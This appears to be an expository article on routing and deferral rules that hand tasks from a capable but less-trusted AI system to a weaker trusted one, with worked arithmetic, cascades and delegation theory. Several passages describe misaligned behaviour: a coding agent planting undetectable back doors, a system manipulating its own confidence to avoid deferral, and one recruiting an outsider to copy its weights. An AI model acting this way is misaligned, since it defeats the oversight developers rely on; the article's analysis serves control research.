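# When a capable AI system should hand control to a weaker but better aligned one

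## What it means for a capable system to hand over control

In machine learning, deferral means passing a decision from one decision-maker to another, either of which can be a model or a person. In one form of the problem, an organisation has a stronger AI system whose intentions or safety are less certain (the capable system) and a weaker one that people judge less likely to do serious harm (the trusted system). A deferral rule, or router, is the procedure for choosing which system acts in each case.

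Suppose a software firm has a new coding agent that outperforms its other systems, and an older model that has run for a long time without incident. Either can be given a spreadsheet to reformat, but it is harder to decide which should rewrite the code that checks passwords. The new agent would probably write better code, but unlike the older model, it could also plant a flaw that nobody at the firm would find. If the firm always uses the new agent, it accepts that risk on every job, and if it always uses the older model, it gets nothing from the agent it paid for. A deferral rule is meant to improve on both policies by giving the older model only some of the jobs.

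### The usual design and its reverse

The oldest work on the subject concerned machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate, the share of characters for which the machine gives no answer. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described an optimum rejection rule (roughly, reject when the best guess is not probable enough) and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. The theory assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention. The penalty might represent further medical tests or routing a caller to a customer representative, two examples from *Learning with Rejection*.

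A fixed penalty for passing on a case ignores how well the next decision-maker will handle it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a model that either predicts or outputs PASS, where the penalty for a PASS is the loss the next decision-maker incurs on that case. They called this method learning to defer, and proved that the older theory is the special case in which the next decision-maker does equally well on everything. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind. A model that passes whenever it is uncertain would send those cases to the doctor, but it should answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then trained two functions together, a classifier that answers and a "rejector" that picks whether the classifier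 or the expert decides.

Routing between language models is the most recent branch. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys dozens of methods, most of them meant to save money. One of these, RouteLLM, learns from human votes on pairs of model answers to predict whether a strong, expensive model would beat a weak, cheap one on a given query. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and a larger one takes over only if that answer looks inadequate.

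In most of this work, a model passes hard cases to something more capable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) lists the usual options for a case that a model rejects as a human expert, a more powerful model, or the collection of more data. When a capable system hands control to a weaker but trusted one, difficulty is no longer a reason to defer, because the weaker system is most likely to fail on hard cases. The weaker system is also usually cheaper, so an extra deferral lowers the quality of the work rather than raising the expense. Confidence becomes a poor guide too. A small model's low confidence is a fair reason to call in a larger one, but a capable system may be highly confident about how to do something it should not do.

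There is some precedent for deferring to a weaker party. In one of the three scenarios that Madras and colleagues simulated, the model could defer to a decision-maker that was less accurate overall and whose accuracy varied between subgroups. Deferring can still help there, because the decision-maker may do better than the model on a particular case. The same principle applies when a capable AI system defers to a weaker but better aligned one, but we can no longer assume that both parties are merely fallible, because the more capable system is also less well aligned.

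### Ten cases

A few measures recur throughout this literature, and a made-up example can define them. Suppose the firm's rule has assigned ten requests. The table shows what each system would have done with each request, though in practice nobody would know all of this.

| Case | Who acts | Capable system | Trusted system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | capable | right | right | right |
| 2 | capable | right | wrong | right |
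| 3 | capable | right | right | right |
| 4 | capable | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | capable | right | right | right |
| 6 | capable | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | capable | wrong | right | wrong |
| 8 | trusted | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | trusted | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | trusted | right | right | right |

Coverage is the share of cases that the first system keeps, here 7 in 10. The deferral rate is the remaining share, here 3 in 10, which goes to the trusted system. Selective risk is the average loss on the cases the first system keeps. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, selective risk here is 1 in 7, or about 14%.

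The capable system alone would have been wrong three times and the trusted system alone four times, but together they are wrong twice. A perfect rule would also have deferred case 7, leaving case 9 as the only error, since neither system gets it right. Deferring case 10 was unnecessary but caused no error.

Selective risk is easy to misread here because it ignores the deferred cases. If the trusted system had failed on all three of them, selective risk would still be 1 in 7, but the pair would have been wrong on four of the ten cases, which is worse than the capable system alone. The measure comes from work on abstention, where rejected cases are not counted. Mozannar and Sontag point out that selective classification, the branch that limits how often a model may abstain, assumes no expert downstream. A low selective risk is also easy to achieve. A rule that let the capable system keep only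 case 1 would have a selective risk of zero and a coverage of 10%.

### Why the stronger system might be the wrong choice

Every wrong answer in the table carries the same penalty, so a clumsy bug counts the same as a deliberate back door. Whether that is reasonable for case 7 depends on why the capable system went wrong there.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, groups risks by which party, if any, has bad intent. Mistakes involve no bad intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who uses the system to attack critical infrastructure. The paper adds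 structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems, and defines them as harms that changing a single system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented. A rule for choosing between two systems would therefore do little to prevent them.

The risk of mistakes is the weakest of these reasons to prefer a less capable system. Shah and colleagues list making AI more capable as the first remedy for mistakes, and a weaker system will usually make more of them. Deferral helps only in cases where the trusted system errs less often or less seriously. The older literature offers ways to look for the capable system's weak spots. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines the first as applying where the right label is itself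 unclear, and the second as applying where the model had little or no training data. Both cases involve ignorance, and a well-built model's confidence score can give some warning of them.

A confidence score gives no such warning of misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system itself represents them as incorrect. (They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases that training instilled and harm that the system makes no effort to hide, so misalignment in their sense need not involve plotting.) Rabanser shows how unreliable reported confidence can be when somebody has a motive to distort it. A dishonest operator can lower a model's confidence for chosen groups of users, and so deny them service, while overall performance stays high. The danger with a misaligned capable system is the opposite, too much confidence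 and too few deferrals, but the weakness is the same because the confidence score is itself an output of the system under suspicion.

Misuse is different again, because the capable system may be doing exactly what the person asking intends. Handing over control then protects against harm because the weaker system is less capable, and its better alignment may not help. A system that reliably does what people ask will also do what criminals ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

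The reasons can also combine. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious outsider to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) off the developer's servers. A rule built to catch suspicious users could miss this because the system initiated the plan.

### What "trusted" can mean

When a firm calls its older model trusted, it could mean that the model has the right aims, that it has passed many tests, or that it could not do much damage if it tried. Evidence for one of these properties is often poor evidence for another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues separately in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. The first claim could be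 true and the second false, in which case the model would be harmless only while it stayed weak.

Testing can justify trust in a system only as far as the testers' access allows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument for the evaluation organisation METR, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. An outside review of this kind checks an argument about the models, which is a much weaker check than an outside test of the models themselves.

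Inability is probably the easiest of the three to establish, because it doesn't require judging a model's aims. Shah and colleagues accept it as one of two ways to argue that a system is safe from misuse. The other is to test the safeguards by attacking them. But inability holds only for a given kind of task, and may not hold for later models. For example, when safety classifiers flag a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a fallback (a switch to a less capable model) sends it to Claude Opus 5. Yet according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 itself falls back to the older Opus 4.8 on some offensive cybersecurity requests. So the same model is the trusted system in biology and the capable one in security. Anthropic says it left Opus 5 without a biology fallback because Opus 5 is less able than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead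 to significant risk. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology and now falls back to Opus 5, a change that didn't require anyone to conclude that the newer model's aims were worse.

A weaker system can also do harm through the access it is given. A model too weak to design malware can still delete a database if the task comes with an administrator's password. Anyone who trusts a system because of its limited abilities needs to consider what it could do with the capable system's tools.

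### When control passes, and who decides

The earliest opportunity to hand over control comes before the capable system has seen the request. Moslem and Kelleher call this pre-generation routing, and it uses the properties of the incoming query, sometimes with information about the available models. At this stage no harm has occurred, and the capable system has had no chance to influence the choice. But there is little evidence to base the choice on. "Rewrite the password check" reads the same whether or not the agent would plant a flaw, so a rule can only sort requests by the kind of task or by who is asking. Such a rule is better suited to preventing misuse than misalignment. The request can also include more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including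 files and web search results, and that any of it can trigger a block.

Control can also pass after the capable system has produced an output but before anyone uses it. The decision to hand over can then be based on the output itself. Each deferred case requires two runs instead of one, and a person or system has to tell good work from bad, which is difficult when the checker is weaker than the system that produced the work. A test suite may be enough to catch ordinary bugs, but it may miss a flaw designed to pass the tests.

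A long task offers many chances to switch, but at each one the agent may already have changed files, sent messages or spent money. The trusted system then has to take over a half-finished job, perhaps built on a design it cannot understand. Anthropic can block a Fable 5 response partway through. With automatic switching on, Claude runs the blocked request again on an Opus model in the same conversation, and Opus stays selected until the user switches back. Rerunning the request works well for a chat answer, but if an agent is halfway through moving a customer database, starting again could be as dangerous as carrying on.

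The simplest arrangement is for the capable system itself to decide when to hand over control, as the model does when it outputs PASS in the scheme of Madras and colleagues. This needs no second component and directly uses the system's own uncertainty, so it is a sensible defence against mistakes. It is close to worthless against misalignment, because a system with other aims could keep exactly the cases it should give up. Alternatively, a component outside the system can decide. Moslem and Kelleher treat the router in every method they cover as a layer separate from the models it selects among. A monitor, meaning a model or classifier that scores another system's inputs, activations or outputs for risk, can also trigger the switch. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes a block by a classifier, which is an outside decision, from a refusal by the model itself, although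 the API reports both as a refusal and uses a further field to identify the classifier responsible.

A person can also decide whether to hand over control. An operator who reviews cases by hand may catch what a classifier misses, but this takes time. The user seems poorly suited to decide when the concern is misuse. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching, but the classifier still determines whether Fable 5 will answer a message as written. If it blocks the request, the conversation pauses, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable 5 again or send the original to a less capable model.

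## The best rule when the risks are known

Suppose the firm knew, for every request, how likely each of its two systems was to complete the job and how likely each was to cause serious harm. It could then choose between them with simple arithmetic. No firm has these numbers, and estimating them from data brings its own problems, but working through the arithmetic first shows what a router needs to estimate. Many routers instead estimate how confident the first system is in its own answer.

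### Chow's rule

The simplest case has a single system that can answer or abstain. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a fixed loss of c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being correct, giving it has an average loss of 1 − p. Under Chow's rule, the system should answer only when 1 − p is below c, which means p is above 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

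The rule requires knowing only whether p is high enough for the system to answer. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that at c = 0.2, the system answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Like most authors, they assume that c is below 0.5, so a system with less than an even chance of being right always abstains.

If the threshold c rises slightly, the system answers a few more cases, each of which has a probability of about c of being wrong. Adding up the errors from each small rise, starting at zero, gives the total error rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* uses this to calculate the error rate directly from the reject function, which gives the share of cases the system rejects at each threshold. The calculation doesn't require the correct answers, but it does require accurate probabilities,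 so it is little use to a firm that doubts its system's honesty.

Some errors can be worse than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state that for any loss function, the rule is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. The same reasoning appears in current language-model systems. *Learning When to Collaborate* (2026) describes a router for medical questions whose training reward gives partial credit for a correct answer after deferral and penalises overconfident errors. Together, the partial credit and the penalty imply a cut-off for the chance of being right, above which answering directly is the better choice. The trained router may use a different cut-off, because it learns from the reward and nobody programs the cut-off into it.

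### Handing over instead of abstaining

In learning to defer, the second system's expected loss on the current case replaces the fixed cost c. The first system should hand over the case whenever that loss is lower than its own. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the case goes to whichever system is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag proved this form of the rule.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a fixed penalty c for calling the second model. The best rule passes a case to the second model only if p2 − p1 exceeds c, where p1 and p2 are the first and second models' chances of being right. When the second model is always right, p2 is 1 and the condition becomes Chow's rule. Otherwise the two rules can disagree. Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of being right, the second has 65%, and c is 0.1. Chow's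 rule would pass the case to the second model, because 60% is below 90%. The two-model rule would leave it with the first, because the gain of 0.05 is smaller than c.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also calculated the loss from a wrong decision. It equals the distance between p2 − p1 and c, so a mistake near the threshold adds almost no loss. A router can be quite inaccurate about cases where the two systems are nearly equal, as long as it is right about cases where they differ a lot.

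In a cascade, c is the expense of running a larger model. The trusted system is usually cheaper to run, so the rules below omit c.

### Adding harm

The two-model rule still treats a planted back door like any other error. To separate them, we can give each system two probabilities for each request: v, that it completes the task, and q, that it causes serious harm. For the capable system these are vC and qC, and for the trusted system vT and qT. Both are needed because a program with a back door may still do everything the customer asked for. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, a study of routers meant to improve safety, also record harm and task completion separately for each model. A system with a low q may also have a low v. Among 44 models that Bhatti and Vaddina compared, the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

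The harm cost H puts both numbers in the same unit by stating how many completed tasks one harmful output would cancel out. Letting the capable system act is then worth vC − H × qC on average, and letting the trusted system act is worth vT − H × qT. The trusted system should act when its figure is higher, which rearranges to:

**H × (qC − qT) > vC − vT**

The left side is the harm the firm avoids by handing over, and the right side is the work it gives up. Dividing both sides by H gives a threshold of (vC − vT) / H. The request should go to the trusted system if the excess harm probability, qC − qT, is above this threshold.

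### Ten thousand requests

Suppose the firm receives 10,000 requests, of which the capable system would complete 90% and the trusted system 70%. The capable system causes serious harm once in 10,000 requests on average, the trusted system never does, and one harm cancels out the value of 1,000 completed tasks. The threshold is the difference in completion rates, 0.2, divided by 1,000, which gives an excess harm probability of 1 in 5,000.

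If the capable system handles everything, it completes 9,000 tasks and causes one harm on average, for a score of 8,000. The trusted system alone scores 7,000. A firm that had to pick one system for all its work should therefore pick the capable one, and the average risk of 1 in 10,000 is below the threshold.

But the risk probably varies from request to request. Suppose that 500 of them, perhaps those involving passwords and payments, account for 80% of the expected harm. Each of these has a risk of 1 in 625, far above the threshold, while the other 9,500 each have a risk of 1 in 47,500, far below it. Routing the 500 to the trusted system loses 100 completed tasks but avoids 0.8 expected harms, which is worth 800 tasks. Together, the two systems complete 8,900 tasks with 0.2 expected harms, for a score of 8,700.

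The gain comes entirely from picking the right 500 requests. If the router chose 500 at random, the firm would give up the same 100 tasks but avoid only 5% of the harm, and the score would fall to 7,950, slightly below the score with no router. In Bhatti and Vaddina's identity, the change in harm equals the deferral rate times the average difference in harm between the two models on the deferred requests. In the firm's case, that is 5% times 1 in 625, or 0.8 harms per 10,000 requests.

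The right policy depends on H, as the table shows for the same 10,000 requests.

| Harm cost H | Threshold for handing over | Capable system only | Trusted system only | Router sends over 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 8,900 | 7,000 | 8,880 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 8,700 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 8,500 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 7,900 |
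| 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | −1,000 | 7,000 | 6,900 |

The capable system should do everything when H, the weight given to harm, is below 125, and the trusted system should when H is above 9,500. Between those values, the router is the best of the three. The range is wide, so a firm may be able to agree on a router without first agreeing on an exact value for H. The router adds most at H = 2,000, where the two systems are equally good overall.

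The example is more favorable than real work in at least one respect, because it assumes that the trusted system's completion rate is 20 percentage points lower on every kind of request. If it could complete only 10% of the 500 risky requests, handing them over would mean 400 fewer completed tasks, and the score at H = 1,000 would be 8,400. That is still higher than 8,000, but by a much smaller margin.

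The harm rate is also invented. For a sense of scale, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) from its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than 1 in 10,000, and many of those were caused by deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. The alert rate may differ from the harm rate, because a monitor can miss harmful actions and flag harmless ones.

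### Why the capable system's confidence is the wrong quantity

Chow's rule uses only the first system's chance of being right, as many routers still do. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) calls token-level confidence (computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it generates) the established deferral signal for cascades of generative models, and traces it to the classical trade-off between errors and rejections. It also finds no earlier cascade study that compared such signals with difficulty estimates based only on the question's text. But the two-system rule depends on a difference between the systems, and the first system's confidence gives information about only one of them.

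Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that deferring based on the first model's confidence alone gives the best possible trade-off if cases rank in the same order by that model's chance of being right as by its advantage over the second model. The two orders match, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on everything, but they can differ when it is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model was a general image classifier and the second was a larger one trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the other pictures. When that fraction was 100%, there was little to gain from using the second model's confidence as well. When it was 4% or 2%, using only the first model's confidence did clearly worse than using both, because it kept sending pictures of other things to the dog specialist.

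Noise causes a similar problem. The researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, so that neither model could do much better than guess on them. The first model was unsure about these pictures and passed them on, which used up deferrals without improving the answers. Their third case of failure, distribution shift, involves risks that change after the rule is set. These were small image classifiers from 2023, but *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) gives the same condition for cascades of language models. Confidence works as a signal for deferring only if it is closely enough related both to correctness and to which errors the next model can correct.

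Cascades in which the strongest model goes first also provide some evidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that check text for false statements, where each model passes the items it is least confident about to the next. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20–30% of items, and larger shares eventually lowered it. For another type, passing on any items lowered accuracy. So weaker models can sometimes correct a stronger one, but the stronger one's low confidence is not a reliable sign that they will.

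Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, try to fix this by splitting the first model's expected loss in two. The irreducible part would remain even if a perfect predictor took over, because the right answer is uncertain. The reducible part is the loss the perfect predictor would remove. If calling that predictor adds a penalty of α, the call lowers the total only when the reducible part exceeds α. Suppose that people disagree about what a sentence means, and the first model's expected loss on it is 0.5, of which 0.48 is irreducible. With α at 0.05, calling the perfect predictor raises the total to 0.53. The model should answer, or abstain if the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.5. A router based only on total uncertainty would probably have called the predictor.

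Peale and colleagues need several independent labels for each input to estimate the two parts, so that the data show where people disagree. Their method clearly beat routing by total uncertainty on synthetic data. On three real datasets it made little difference once the first model's confidence was well calibrated, because inputs with more irreducible loss tended to have more total loss too. Routing by confidence may therefore often be good enough for ordinary errors. Their theory also assumes that the second predictor is stronger everywhere, whereas the trusted system is the weaker one.

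If both systems would leak a customer's data with the same probability, qC − qT is zero and handing over does not reduce the risk, however large qC is. The firm therefore needs a third option, which is to refuse the request. In this simple model, refusing completes no task and causes no harm, so it scores zero and is the best choice whenever both systems score below zero. At H = 1,000, a trusted system with a 70% chance of success and a 1 in 500 chance of harm scores 0.7 − 2, or −1.3. A capable system with the same chance of harm would also score below zero, so the firm should refuse.

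Confidence also doesn't reveal intent. In the 10,000-request example, the right 500 requests carry 80% of the harm. If the capable system's confidence were unrelated to harm, the 500 requests with the lowest confidence would carry only about 5%, the same as a random 500. They would carry even less if the system planted flaws mainly in code it understands well. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes strategic deception from errors caused by uncertainty, and therefore tests measures of confidence specifically in deceptive settings. It also draws only cautious conclusions from a model's high reported belief in a false answer, because it is hard to construct examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest.

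Better calibration doesn't help here. Calibration adjusts confidence scores so that, for instance, answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Rabanser shows that the usual adjustments made after training cannot repair a bad ranking, because they raise or lower the scores without changing their order. If the risky request ranks 4,000th before the adjustment, it still does afterwards, and a router that hands over the bottom 500 will still miss it.

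### Budgets and limits

The rule requires a value for H, which many organisations would struggle to name. Franc and colleagues note that an error and a rejection may not have the same physical units. Some firms would also say that no amount of finished work could make up for certain harms. H is then infinite, and the rule hands over every request on which the capable system is even slightly more dangerous than the weaker one, which may be nearly all of them. Such a firm may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to choose a value for H.

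Franc and colleagues compare two kinds of limit for a classifier that can abstain. In the bounded-improvement model, the firm caps selective risk and seeks the highest coverage within that cap. In the bounded-coverage model, it sets a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as a fixed cost. The system keeps a case if its expected loss is below a threshold, hands it over if the loss is above, and may have to decide at random if the two are equal. The models differ only in how they set the threshold. With a minimum coverage of 95%, the firm in the example would hand over the 500 riskiest requests, as it did at H = 1,000.

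A cap on average risk needs more care, because safe requests can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the firm requires that the capable system's average risk on the requests it keeps be no more than 1 in 20,000. The 9,500 ordinary requests are well under this, at 1 in 47,500, so the system can also keep 177 of the dangerous ones, each with a risk 32 times the cap. The firm has in effect treated one harm as equal to only 125 tasks, the value of H that puts a risk of 1 in 625 exactly on the threshold. If the firm would have set H higher when asked directly, the cap is too loose. A cap also has to hold in practice, and *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that a routing policy alone does not check statistically whether each stage keeps its errors within its allowance.

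The other common limit is on how often the system can hand over. The trusted decision-maker may be a person with time for only 200 cases a day, or customers may tolerate only so many answers from the weaker model. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a cap on the deferral rate is equivalent to some fixed penalty per deferral. If every case counts equally toward the cap, the firm can rank cases by how much it gains from handing each one over, then hand them over in that order until it reaches the cap.

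The idea comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked how to reject a false hypothesis as often as possible while limiting how often a true one is rejected. The best test rejects the hypothesis when the observation is more than k times as likely under the alternative, where the limit determines k. A router can apply the same test to harmful and harmless requests. In the example, the 500 risky requests account for 80% of the harm but only about 5% of the harmless traffic, a ratio of 16. For the remaining requests, the ratio is about 0.2. If the firm is willing to hand over 5% of harmless requests, it should hand over the 500 risky requests.

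*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) extends the lemma to more than two actions and more than one limit. The system scores each action by its expected benefit minus k times the budget it uses, then takes the action with the highest score. When the only choice is whether to hand over, it hands over the cases whose benefit per unit of budget is greater than k. With several limits, each limit has its own multiplier.

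Ranking requests by the harm avoided per completed task lost can give a different order from ranking them by danger. Suppose 250 of the 500 risky requests are routine and 250 are difficult. A routine request has a harm probability of 12 in 10,000, and handing it over loses 0.1 completed tasks on average. A difficult request has a harm probability of 20 in 10,000, and handing it over loses 0.3. The firm is willing to give up 25 tasks. If it starts with the most dangerous requests, it can hand over 83 difficult ones and avoid about 0.17 harms on average. If it starts with the requests that avoid the most harm per task lost, it can hand over all 250 routine ones and avoid 0.3.

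Finding the best rule can be harder under a deferral budget than under a price. Charusaie and Samadi prove that the budget problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every large instance quickly) if the rule must treat identical cases identically. Suppose one standard request makes up 8% of the firm's traffic and the budget is 5%. Handing over all of these requests would exceed the budget, and handing over none would waste it. Charusaie and Samadi solve this by letting the system choose at random in borderline cases, for example by handing over five out of every eight such requests. With a single limit, finding k is then easy, because tightening the limit always moves k in the same direction.

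Choosing at random is harmless when the worry is honest mistakes but less suitable against misuse, because a person who wants the capable system could repeat the same request until that system handles it. The firm could prevent this by choosing at random once per user and keeping that choice. Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on fairness limits, using data on reoffending and income, so their experiments do not show how well it would control rare and serious harms.

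## How much misalignment a capability advantage can outweigh

The harm rule takes each system's probability of causing serious harm as given. For a misaligned system, that probability depends on what the system is trying to achieve, how much it knows and what it is able to do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses these three properties to analyse when someone should let an imperfectly aligned agent decide on their behalf. People often do this already. For example, an investor may hire a financial adviser who charges more than the investor would like, because the adviser's judgement is worth more than the fee.

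In their framework, a principal can decide for herself or delegate to an agent. The agent's accuracy is how good its beliefs are, its value alignment is how closely its aims match hers, and its reach is the set of options and problems open to it. If she has several possible agents, she should choose the one with the best expected result, so a firm could use the framework to compare its capable system with its trusted one.

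### Delegating every decision

Suppose at first that the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, and that they differ only in what they believe. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out when a person should be willing to let an expert make any decision for her, whatever it might be. The condition is total trust. If she learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, her own estimate must then be at least t as well:

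**Eπ[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t**

Here Eπ is her expectation and E is the expert's. Total trust concerns only the expert's beliefs, so a system can receive it without being "trusted" in the sense of unlikely to do harm.

For example, suppose a manager thinks a fault is equally likely to be in the database or the network, and has to bet a day's work on one of them. On her own, she expects to break even. Her AI agent will be 80% confident in the database if the fault is there, and 90% confident in the network if it is there. The agent would therefore always bet correctly, and she would gain a day by delegating. But if the agent were always 80% confident in the wrong answer, she would lose a day every time she delegated.

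Dorst and colleagues prove that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to an expert if, and only if, she totally trusts the expert. To see why total trust is necessary, suppose that a manager who learns that her agent expects a project to earn at least 100 would herself expect only 90. If the agent can choose between the project and a guaranteed payment of just under 100, it will pick the project whenever its estimate is 100 or more. The manager expects only 90 in those cases, so she would do better by always taking the payment.

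Dorst and colleagues found a case where a person trusts an expert on every yes-or-no question but should still refuse to delegate to it. The expert has to accept or decline an option that pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three possibilities is true. The expert will accept whatever it turns out to believe, but the person expects to lose 0.26 on average if it does. This can happen because yes-or-no questions leave out the sizes of the payoffs.

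The requirement becomes stricter once the agent's values can differ too. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. She should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that she would have after learning this. It also follows that if the agent thinks one event more likely than another, she must not think it less likely after learning the agent's views. They describe this as near-perfect alignment, but it only constrains rankings, so the agent can still put different numbers on the outcomes than she does.

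A single disagreement violates the condition. Suppose an agent with certain beliefs and values would choose fast code where the firm, knowing those beliefs and values, would choose secure code. We can then describe two plans that have the same result unless the agent has those beliefs and values, in which case one produces fast code and the other secure code. The agent picks the fast plan, and the firm would have done better by choosing for itself. The proof assumes that such plans are always available and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also needs two technical conditions, one about how the agent breaks ties. Making the agent more accurate would not help the firm, because the agent and the firm would still rank the plans differently.

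### Delegating some decisions

A disagreement does no damage if it never affects a choice, and no firm faces every possible decision. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't, but she doesn't know x yet. Her agent will be either 60% or 40% confident of rain. She thinks the agent is far too timid, so if she learned it was at 60%, she would be sure of rain, and if she learned it was at 40%, she would be sure of no rain.

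If x is 0.5, the agent accepts the bet exactly when it is going to rain, which is worth 0.25 to her on average, compared with nothing if she decides alone. If x is 0.9, the agent declines at either level of confidence, as she would have. She loses nothing by delegating, whatever x is, even though the two of them sometimes disagree. If she learned that the agent's confidence was 60%, she would want to accept the bet at x = 0.9, and the agent would still decline. This disagreement rules out delegating every decision, but it does no harm if she delegates only bets on rain.

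That disagreement is about facts, but an agent with different values will usually make some choices that the principal really regrets. Delegating to it is therefore worthwhile only if it benefits her on average. In the framework, each decision is a gamble that the agent can accept or reject. For herself and for the agent, the principal adds up the loss from each possible mistake (accepting a losing gamble or rejecting a winning one), weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If both would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's total is no higher than her own.

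An agent that passes this test may still be the wrong choice for some decisions, as the capable system was for 500 of the firm's 10,000 requests.

### Alice, Bob and two boxes

Herrmann and colleagues work through two examples in which Alice can open a box or leave it shut. Leaving it shut gives a payoff of zero. If she delegates the choice to Bob, he first looks inside another box, which rules out one value for Alice's box, and then decides whether to open hers. The paper scores each of them by losses minus gains but does not count the gains consistently, so the figures below are Alice's average payoffs.

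In the first example, the box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If Alice keeps control, she opens it and gets 2 on average. If she delegates to Bob, his payoff from opening is equally likely to be hers plus 4 or hers minus 3. With the extra 4, he opens the box whatever he has seen, so Alice still averages 2. With the deduction of 3, he opens it only if he has seen the −5 elsewhere. That happens a third of the time and leaves a box worth 5.5 on average, so Alice averages 1.83. Delegating is therefore worth 23/12, or about 1.92, which is slightly less than 2, so Alice should keep control.

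If Bob had shared Alice's preferences, he would have opened the box unless he saw the 8, and she would have averaged 2.33. His information was therefore worth 0.33 to her, and his misalignment lowered her average by 0.42.

The second box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so Alice leaves it shut and gets $0. Bob judges each amount by its square root, keeping any minus sign, so −$400 counts as −20 and $225 counts as 15.

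| Value Bob sees elsewhere | Average left, to Alice | Average left, to Bob | Does Bob open? | Alice gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 116.7 | 10 | yes | 116.7 |
| 25 | −25 | 1.7 | yes | −25 |
| 100 | −50 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 225 | −91.7 | −1.7 | no | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so delegating is worth about 22.9 to Alice, and she should do it. (This treats a tie, as in the third row, as a decision not to open. If Bob opened the box then too, she would average 10.4.)

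Taking square roots shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so the possible loss of 400 worries Bob less than it worries Alice. Herrmann and colleagues instead call him risk-averse and credit this with shielding her from that loss. After seeing the 25, however, he opens a box that she would have left shut. If he had her preferences, he would open it only after seeing the −400 in another box, and she would average 29.2. Bob's information is therefore worth 29.2 to her, but his preferences reduce that by 6.25.

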